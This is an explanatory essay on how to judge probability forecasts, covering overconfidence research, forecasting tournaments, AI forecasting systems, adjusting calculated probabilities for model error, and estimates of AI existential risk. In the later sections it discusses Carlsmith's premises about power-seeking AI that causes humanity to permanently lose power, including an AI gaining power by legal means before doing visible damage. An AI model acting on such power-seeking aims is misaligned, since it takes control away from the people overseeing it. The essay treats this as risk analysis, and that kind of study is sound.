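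This is strong evidence for using a formula when a good one exists. But building one requires many similar cases, the same facts about each, and a record of how each turned out. A parole board has all three, the space agencies wondering about Mars have none, and the intelligence agencies had them for only some of the questions in the tournament.

A formula can also leave out something important. Meehl imagined one that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. If you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Your knowledge of broken legs is a model in the weak sense, and here it predicts better than the formula, which is a model in the strong sense. Meehl worried that experts often think they have found such an exception when they haven't, and wrongly override the formula.

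Superforecasters may improve on a formula when people react to events in ways it doesn't cover. Marc Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, told Gossett that models explain well how a virus spreads through an unrestrained population, but that people who have read the models can do better once governments impose restrictions and the public decides whether to comply. In April 2020, his colleagues gave a 50% chance that between 3,900 and 19,000 people in California would have died of COVID-19 by the end of June. The total was 6,082. This example illustrates Koehler's idea but does little to confirm it, because it is a single question with a wide range, and the company picked it afterwards.

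Simple models also do better than complicated ones in uncertain situations, according to *Bayes' Broadsword*, a blog post based on a talk about forecasting. It recommends combining several methods instead of looking for the best one, as the Good Judgment Project did with its volunteers.

### What happens when people are nearly certain

In the trivia results that Alexander used against "one in a million", Slate Star Codex reports that people who were 99% sure were wrong 20% of the time, those who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 were wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million were wrong 5% of the time. People who were more certain were right more often, but they all greatly underestimated their chance of error.

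Alexander didn't name the experiments. The figures resemble those in *Knowing with Certainty*, a 1977 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and had them state the odds that their answer was right. People were overconfident with several types of question, and believed their odds enough to bet money on them.

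In Alexander's other example, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained a number in the Boston phone book, and the ranges missed 40% of the time. This appears to come from an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, which included a question about how many physicians and surgeons were listed in Boston's Yellow Pages. In that experiment, 426 of 1,000 ranges missed the true value, when only about 20 should have.

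Overconfidence depends partly on which questions researchers choose, though. A quiz with many trick questions will make almost anyone look overconfident. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked Germans in 1991 which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger, the overconfidence almost disappeared. Nobody knows whether questions about the future of technology are more like the random pairs of cities or the trick questions.

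The Good Judgment data contain a milder form of the same problem. Forecasters other than the superforecasters typically did slightly better when Friedman and colleagues moved their most extreme forecasts toward the middle. Superforecasters did worse with the same change, so practice, feedback or talent can make even probabilities near zero informative. But these were forecasts like 2% on questions that closed within months, so we can't infer from them whether anyone can distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

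### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, mainly to estimate long-term dangers to humanity. It also asked about the near future, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

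| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who gave 2.3% to the Olympiad result would get a Brier score of 0.95 for that question, close to the worst possible. Both groups were wrong in the same direction on all four results, though four is a small sample and the results aren't independent, since a general advance in language models would improve all of them.

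They underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue. Meehl would have expected this, though the rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

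More recent forecasts have also often underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, in 2026, although leading forecasters, both human and AI, had given this only a 5% chance that summer.

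Extending a trend can still produce a forecast that is too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at the AI testing organisation METR, forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a human engineer. The best model in January could complete tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by March. The uncertainty was large, from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too conservative.

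Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, included many numerical predictions. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%.

Whether a forecast is too high or too low may depend on what we measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The projected tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. So a forecaster could have underestimated progress on every benchmark and still overestimated how much work AI would do. The Persuasion Tournament's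 AI questions were mostly about benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about AI's effects on the world.

### Language models as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, July 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the average of the site's users but were still well behind superforecasters.

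The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench. Half of its score comes from questions about data series such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction platforms, which often need more judgment. In October 2025, superforecasters led every model with a Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put their lead at 0.017 and extrapolated the trend to predict that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

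Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and the AI systems had answered different questions later. Good Judgment also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it may have been copying human judgment.

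Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question on the site's own scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. The top four individual places still went to people. In a separate Metaculus competition that August, AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports this result and takes back his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best people, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

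These systems don't fit either kind of forecast exactly. A computer calculates the number, but nobody can list the inputs and rules behind it and dispute one of them, as they could with the lottery. The leading system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. That seems closer to how a team of superforecasters works than to Meehl's formulas. If so, the system's success is further evidence that weighing considerations without an explicit model can produce accurate numbers.

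Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to harder ones. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as has everyone else.

### Events decades away

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the near future. Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Accuracy and the value of precision held up across the time horizons in their data, but they say they can't draw conclusions about forecasts several years ahead. In Kokotajlo's summary, political events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty.

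Long-range forecasters also can't learn the way superforecasters did. A volunteer in the tournament could find out within a few months that only 70% of her 90% forecasts came true, and adjust. Someone who starts making thirty-year forecasts at 35 will get her first results at 65. The tournament also provides little evidence about very unlikely events, because IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would usually lie between 10% and 90%.

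The Persuasion Tournament found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as the others did, so we can't use short-range records to decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

Formulas don't solve the problem, because Grove's results depend on hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes. We have no such cases for the first landing on Mars or the first superintelligent AI. A critic who rejects a judgmental forecast of such an event because nobody has tested judgment over thirty years would have to reject a calculated forecast for the same reason, unless its model has passed tests of its own.

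More questions from the Persuasion Tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Even the 2030 results will test forecasts made only eight years in advance.

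## Why a calculated probability is not yet a forecast

A model in the strong sense gives the probability of an event assuming the model is right. This is the probability within the model. Someone who has to act on the number needs an all-things-considered probability, which also allows for the chance that the model is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to convert a calculated probability into an all-things-considered one. Let X be the event and M the claim that the model is sound. If X happens, M is either true or false, so

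P(X) = P(X and M) + P(X and not M)

The chance that X and M are both true is the chance of M times the chance of X given M, which we write as P(X|M). Treating "not M" the same way gives

P(X) = P(X|M) P(M) + P(X|not M) P(not M)

The model provides only P(X|M). Suppose it puts a disaster at one in a million. You are 99% sure that the model is sound, and you think the disaster would have a 1% chance if it isn't. Then

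P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the model's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model had given one in a billion, or zero, the answer would still be about 1 in 10,000.

Model error matters much less for ordinary probabilities. If the model gives 20% and you are 99% sure of it, your answer has to be between 19.8% and 20.8%, however likely you think the event would be if the model were wrong. In 2015 Alexander argued that only an extreme probability needs a calculated model. The formula shows that to justify an extreme probability with a model, you also have to be almost certain that the model is sound, or have other reasons to think the event unlikely.

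A forecast should allow for the chance that its model is wrong, even if a faulty model is as likely to give too low a number as too high a one. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) uses the example of an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Perhaps a bug hid an even better chance, but without the model you would have said about 50%, so discovering a flaw should take you back towards that. If a man had heard the same figure from an angel in a hallucination, nobody would accept it on the grounds that the angel might equally have been too cautious. If you are 99% sure of the model, and would say 50% without it, your forecast should be 99.5%.

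Lotteries are an exception. If Bob is one of a billion players in a fair draw, his chance of winning is one in a billion. His chance is the same if someone has rigged the draw, because you have no reason to think they rigged it for Bob. P(X|not M) then equals P(X|M), so doubting the model doesn't change the forecast.

### One in 10^135

Alexander's 2015 post on overconfidence includes a story about investment bankers who said their trading strategy had only a 1 in 10^135 chance of failing in a given year. The strategy failed the next year, during the financial crisis of 2007.

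In August 2007, many funds that traded by mathematical models suddenly lost money. Khandani and Lo, who studied the episode, mention that some of the most consistently profitable ones lost 5% to 30% within the month. One of Goldman Sachs's main hedge funds had lost 27% since the start of the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far prices typically move, so these moves were 25 times the typical size. Commentators took Viniar to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years, though the bankers themselves probably never gave that number.

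*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates what Viniar's remark would imply if daily losses followed a bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations would happen on about one trading day in 44, a loss of at least five about once in 14,000 years, and a loss of at least 25 about once in 1.3 × 10^135 years. The last figure is so close to Alexander's that the paper is almost certainly the source. If so, outsiders calculated the number after the losses by taking Viniar's words literally.

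Dowd and colleagues also made a slip that illustrates their point about trusting calculations. They squared the chance of one such day to find the chance of two in a row but dropped a percent sign, so their answer of about 10^−271 is 10,000 times too high. The error hardly matters because the probability is so small either way.

A more serious mistake is their claim that it would make no practical difference if real losses had fatter tails than a bell curve, meaning that extreme losses were more common. They imagined the probability rising to about 10^−36, which is still negligible, but it could rise much further. Under a common fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 74,000 trading days, or 300 years. Goldman would still have been unlucky to see several in a week, but each is more than 10^130 times as likely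 under this distribution as under a bell curve.

The losses are evidence about which curve is right. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners excused the loss as a ten-standard-deviation event, which has a chance of about one in 10^23 under a bell curve. Suppose that before the loss you gave a one in a million chance to a rival curve, under which such a loss happens on one day in a million. The loss would make the rival more than 100 billion times as likely as the bell curve.

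In *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, the economist Kay (2015) describes a more avoidable case. Switzerland tied the franc to the euro from 2011 until January 2015, when it ended the policy and the franc jumped. Viniar's successor called the jump a "20-plus standard deviation" event. Some banks had used the franc's past daily movements to estimate how much it might move, sometimes with data from the years when the Swiss were holding it steady. Anyone who knew about the policy could see that it might end, though not when. Kay thinks extreme outcomes are much more often "off-model" events like this than very unlikely events that a model describes correctly.

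### Estimating the chance that a model is wrong

To use the formula, a forecaster needs P(M), the chance that the model is sound. She can estimate it from a base rate of errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They also report that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give drugs, although lives depend on it. From these rates, they guess that a risk assessor has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of making a mistake in each simple calculation.

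But she has to decide whether a physicist's safety report belongs with biomedical papers, hospital charts or something else. She also has to consider different kinds of error. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of an American nuclear bomb in 1954 understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. If each of the three parts has a 99% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 97% chance of being right.

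Ord and colleagues apply this to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, such as the fear that one at Brookhaven in New York would create "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying stars, and put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%, over a million times the physicists' calculated risk.

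The argument did have a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to below one in a trillion a year, which shows that an argument can be unsound even when its conclusion is true.

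P(X|not M) is usually even harder to estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If we allow a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, 10^−40 no longer affects the answer, which then depends on the chance of disaster given a flaw. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the expected number of deaths from running the collider is 6,500 if that chance is 1%, and less than one if it is one in a million.

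Ord and colleagues thought nobody had a good basis for either figure and wanted further analysis before the collider started. A physicist could reply that most conceivable errors in the safety argument wouldn't make the Earth any more likely to disappear. That seems right to me, but it is an informal judgment about errors that nobody has found.

Forecasters can rely less on such judgments by finding independent arguments. If two arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about one in a million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single argument. The final safety study for the Geneva collider took roughly this approach. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and that if some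 could last and lose their charge, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. But someone still has to judge whether the arguments share a hidden assumption, as the 300 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem might.

P(M) and P(X|not M) usually come from judgment, so even an all-things-considered forecast that starts with a calculation depends on knowledge that counts as a model only under the weak definition. A critic who rejects every number that rests on judgment can still say what follows from a model's assumptions, but can't say how likely the event is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and that people who manage risks often have to extract probabilities from experts' qualitative opinions.

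A long record of successful predictions helps because the forecaster can use the model's past error rate. She still has to judge whether the next case resembles the earlier ones, and the banks misjudged this with the franc.

### Putting the doubts into a larger model

A defender of the strong definition could say that the formula is itself a model, because it has stated inputs and a rule, and anyone who accepts the 99% and the other two probabilities must get 1 in 10,000. This is true, but the larger model contains guesses, as the treaty calculation does, and it could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for errors in its parts, but a further argument is needed to allow for the possibility that the whole argument is flawed. That further argument could also be flawed, and so on.

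Ord and colleagues apply the problem to their own paper. In their main example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, and their method raises this to one in a million. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and we should take the report at face value. The answer is then

0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6 ≈ 10^−7

or one in ten million. So even serious doubt about the method reduces its answer only tenfold, and leaves it a hundred times higher than the report's.

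Further rounds of doubt can sometimes matter more. Suppose you start with the model's one in a million, and in every round you are 99% sure of the previous answer and otherwise fall back on 1%, the estimate you would have made without a model. One round gives about 1 in 10,000, ten rounds give about 1 in 1,000, and with endless rounds the answer approaches 1%. This is a mistake if you are counting the same doubt each time. If you suspect that 99% was too generous, you should lower it once, to whatever you believe after considering everything you can think of.

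That stops the regress, but with a credence instead of another calculation. The larger model is still useful because other people can use it to see which judgments matter most.

### Averaging over rival models

Often a forecaster has several models and doesn't know which to believe. If exactly one of them is right, the formula extends to

P(X) = P(X|M₁) P(M₁) + P(X|M₂) P(M₂) + …

A blogger gives the example of Harriet, who is undecided between three simplified views of the danger from AI:

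| View | Harriet's credence in it | Chance that AI kills everyone if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself and nobody can stop it | 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Progress is slower, and early accidents lead to controls | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| The current boom is hype, and human-level AI is a century away | 25% | One in a trillion | Almost 0% |

Her overall probability is about 5.7%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the most pessimistic view, which she thinks is probably false. If she moved five points of credence to that view from the middle one, her answer would rise to about 10.7%. It would barely change if the sceptics' figure were one in a thousand instead of one in a trillion. Her answer depends mostly on the 5% credence she gives the most pessimistic view, and she can't derive that credence from any of the three views.

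Keeping the views separate helps her learn. If she reads that laboratories guard dangerous viruses badly, she can raise the 1% in the middle view without changing the other two. But her credences add up to 100%, so she has left no room for a fourth view that nobody has thought of. If she gave such a view 10% credence, and assumed a 10% chance of disaster under it, her answer would rise to about 6.1%.

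The same blogger worries about what averaging does to the estimates of people who know very little. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the chance that our universe is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea but, when pressed for numbers, says the chance could be anywhere from 10^−100 to 1 and gives a 1% probability to each power of ten in between. His middle estimate is 10^−50. The journalist puts the average, 1 in 230, in a headline.

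The journalist's arithmetic is right, but about 90% of the answer comes from the 1% probability that the cosmologist gave to chances above one in ten. He got that 1% by spreading the probability evenly over 100 powers of ten, which reflected his ignorance rather than anything he knew about simulations. If he had started at 10^−1000 instead of 10^−100, the average would have been 1 in 2,300, though he surely has no opinion about the difference between those two chances. Averaging gives a meaningful result only if the weights express something the forecaster believes.

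### Saying which number you mean

People often report a probability without making clear whether it allows for model error. *What’s this probability you’re reporting?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone who gives an event 90%, hears that this is very confident, and replies that 90% is only the credence "according to my model". The post finds three things this could mean, and problems with each:

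- The model may be deterministic, like an engineer's model of a bridge that either stands or falls. Then it contains no probabilities, and the 90% must come from doubts about the model.
- The model may include random events, such as shocks to an economy. Then its probabilities describe the economy's behaviour, which is different from the speaker's uncertainty about it.
- The speaker may be averaging several models, nine of which predict the event while one doesn't. Then listeners need to know why she chose those ten and how she weighted them. If she used her considered judgment, the 90% is close to being her all-things-considered probability after all.

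A commenter suggests a simpler reading, that the speaker is reporting P(X|M), the probability of X if her understanding is correct. This is clear and useful to report, as long as listeners know they still need the rest of the formula.

*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contrasts "inside view norms", under which people report what their model implies, with "Knightian norms", under which they first adjust for flaws and gaps they can't identify. Ngo thinks that confusion between the two has spoiled many conversations about AI. The name "Knightian" comes from Frank Knight, who wrote about uncertainty that can't be measured, but Ngo does quantify it, based on how long someone has studied a subject and how many successful predictions they have made.

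In Ngo's example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and another answers that nobody can forecast such things so confidently. They end up arguing about forecasting instead of AI. Ngo recommends saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which the listener can discuss without agreeing on how much to trust the model. Anyone who does give a number should say whether it has been adjusted for how much they trust the model.

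The adjustment needn't make a forecast less alarming. Suppose the 90% is a probability within a model that the speaker gives a 60% chance of being right. If she would put catastrophe at 10% were the model wrong, her all-things-considered probability is 58%. If she would put it at 80%, the result is 86%. A commenter on Ngo's post makes this point, adding that doubts about a model are comforting only if you had some other reason to be comforted.

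Ngo admits that people often handle the unknown part carelessly. Someone who thinks "50% yes, 20% no, 30% unknown" might report a 50% chance of catastrophe, which treats the unknown part as safe. If asked about the chance of survival, she might say 20%, which treats the unknown part as unsafe. Her two answers add up to only 70% because each time she set P(X|not M) to zero for the outcome she was asked about.

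People can also have a model and not believe its output. In *Models vs beliefs*, a blogger weighs things like shooting and defence and ranks the basketball player Draymond Green's best period at about 45th this century. The analyst Ben Taylor ranks it 22nd. Offered a million dollars for the right answer, the blogger would say 22nd, because Taylor knows more about basketball. The blogger still thinks the 45th-place ranking is worth sharing, since nobody would learn much from a discussion in which everyone repeated Taylor's. But anyone who takes "45th" as the blogger's bet has misunderstood.

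Some forecasters now publish their models' output as well as their own all-things-considered forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the two separately. Eli Lifland's forecast for when AI would take over programming at the leading companies was about a year and a half later than the model's. But his forecast for when AI would match top human experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the ways AI could speed up chip research and the wider economy. The group published the list after several newspapers had confused its numbers, in some cases by presenting the result of a model run with Lifland's inputs as the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo.

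## AI risk estimates that come from calculated models

Anyone who wants a calculated estimate of AI risk can choose from several, because people have been multiplying guesses about it since at least 2015. In that year's post on overconfidence, Alexander used a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned the most-cited researchers in AI. These researchers gave human-level AI a better than 70% chance of arriving within a century. If it did, they saw a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Alexander multiplied the three numbers:

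0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.5%

This is a model in the strong sense, so readers can check it, and it seems to contain a mistake. In a chain of probabilities, each one has to be conditional on all the earlier steps. Alexander describes the 10% as conditional only on human-level AI, not on superintelligence. If so, the 50% doesn't belong in the calculation, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, twice Alexander's figure.

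In the same post, Alexander used multiplication more safely to argue that "one in a million" was too low for human-level AI this century. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rat's brain already contains all the hard parts of intelligence, so that the rest is a matter of scale, and a 10% chance that researchers can match a rat's brain this century. This route alone then gives about a 1% chance of human-level AI. Any route Alexander forgot would only raise the total, so he didn't need a complete list.

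### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI does need a complete list, because it estimates the total risk. It concerns AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand their strategic position. Carlsmith asked whether such systems would seek power in ways that nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

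| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
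| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10% but didn't publish new probabilities for the premises. Doubling the third one to 80% would give about 10%, and so would raising each of the first five by about 15%, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. These changes would call for different responses, because the first would mean that he thought safety was much harder, and the second that he was slightly more pessimistic about all five premises. So the 5% was a calculated forecast that people could dispute premise by premise, but the higher figure was a judgmental one.

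Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own numbers. Their results varied enormously, with a median of about 9%. A few reviewers left premises blank because they didn't accept how Carlsmith had divided the problem.

People estimating a late step in a long chain may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who considers the fifth premise while picturing today's AI may give too low a number, because by that stage AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. But governments would also have noticed the damage, which could make a takeover less likely. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

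The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith's argument treats survival as the default. Soares thinks catastrophe is the default, and several things must go right to prevent it. Someone has to build a safe AI and then use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The choice of default matters most to people who have little idea how likely each step is. Someone who gives each of six steps a 50% chance gets a risk of 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six, but 98.4% if survival does.

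The answers differ because the two lists contain different events. Rewording alone can't change the answer, since you still get 5% if you replace each of Carlsmith's premises with its opposite and adjust the probabilities to match. Carlsmith's list leaves out disasters that happen in other ways, and a list like Soares's leaves out the possibility that people muddle through, as they have with most dangers so far.

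### An interactive version of the argument

In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with about 150 parts, which one reader hoped would satisfy the economist Tyler Cowen's demand for a mathematical model of AI risk. It works like this:

1. The user chooses a date, such as 2070, and sets a slider for each of the six premises. The model multiplies the six numbers. In the modellers' own demonstration, the result was 0.37%.
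2. She can add the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, and decide how much weight each person gets.
3. She can replace each single answer with a distribution that matches how widely the reviewers disagreed. The model then draws from the distributions many times and multiplies each set of draws. In one such run, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%, and one in 20 above 27%.
4. She states how much risk she would infer from general considerations alone, such as the record of past predictions about technology. The model combines this with the result of the earlier steps, using weights that she chooses.

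The fourth step is meant to allow for errors in Carlsmith's argument. Some general considerations raise the estimate, such as the fact that humans have displaced many less intelligent species. Others lower it, such as the many past arguments that doom was near, which turned out to be wrong. People who predict disasters may also forget that others will hear the warning and act on it.

The weights can matter as much as the premises. Suppose the premises imply 8% and the general considerations imply 2%. If the user trusts the premises three times as much, the weighted average is 6.5%. If she trusts both equally, it is 5%. Participants in Martin's workshop on the model wanted equal weights, which gave the general considerations more influence than the default setting did.

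They also disputed the structure. Some wanted to split the third premise, because how likely someone is to build an unsafe system is a different question from how hard it is to build a safe one. The $1 trillion threshold seemed artificial to them, since an AI might gain power by entirely legal means and do no visible damage until it was too late. The third premise can also be true even when a careful company has a safe AI to use for defence.

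A single input can hide several estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defensive AI exists by the fifth step. If a takeover would succeed 10% of the time against it and 70% of the time without it, the right input is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. That happens to be Carlsmith's figure, but someone who disagrees with him about defensive AI has no separate input to change. Splitting the premise would help, though the new inputs would also be guesses.

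Martin, Chrisman and Englander think models can nevertheless help opponents agree. In their example, environmental groups, oil companies and fishermen had fought for decades over what to do with old oil platforms off the California coast. After they had a model to argue about, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. That is encouraging, but biologists could check some of the facts in that dispute by diving down and counting the fish around the platforms. Nobody can inspect an AI takeover, so a model can help two people find which premise they disagree about without giving them a way to settle it.

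### When more uncertainty seems to mean less risk

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used the same kind of chain and arrived at 1.6%. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk in 2022, asking for the probabilities of steps similar to Carlsmith's but assuming that advanced AI would be invented. A conventional calculation, averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages, gave 18.7%.

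Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was above 50%. The 1.6% is a kind of average of all 5,000 results.

To see why so many results are low, imagine a chain of only two steps. For each step, half of the people say 10% and half say 90%. The computer is equally likely to produce any of these:

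- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

Three of the four results are below 10%, because one low answer is enough to make the product low, and a high answer to the other question can't make up for it. But the ordinary average of the four is 25%, exactly what you get from 50% × 50%. This is true in general. If X and Y are drawn independently and E stands for the average, then

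E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Spreading out the answers therefore doesn't change the average of the products, as long as each question's average stays the same. Bates's simulation followed this rule. The ordinary average of its 5,000 results was 9.65%, and multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers directly, as a reader asked Bates to do, gave 9.74%.

The 1.6% came from a different average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and turn the result back into a probability. In the two-step example this gives 12.5%, half the ordinary average. The conventional 18.7% also used this average, but applied it to each question separately, which is why it doesn't match 9.7% either.

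For someone who has to act, the ordinary average is the right one. If a coin toss decides whether you draw from an urn with 1% white balls or one with 49%, your chance of drawing white is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a white ball wins you $80 and any other ball costs you $20, you gain $5 per draw on average, but you would turn the bet down if you believed the 9% figure.

The choice mattered in practice because Bates was writing for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had said a probability of 3% would be low enough to change its direction. Bates's 1.6% is below that threshold, and 9.7% is well above it.

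Bates correctly replied that the geometric mean is a respectable way to combine several experts' forecasts of one event. But nobody had made these 5,000 forecasts. The computer that produced them might combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next. A few very low answers also had a large effect. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

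The method works better for aliens because the question there is how likely we are to see no other civilisations, which the average number doesn't tell us. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy got ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of seeing nobody. Uncertainty about the number therefore makes it less surprising that we see none. With AI, we want to know the chance of catastrophe, which is an average over the possibilities.

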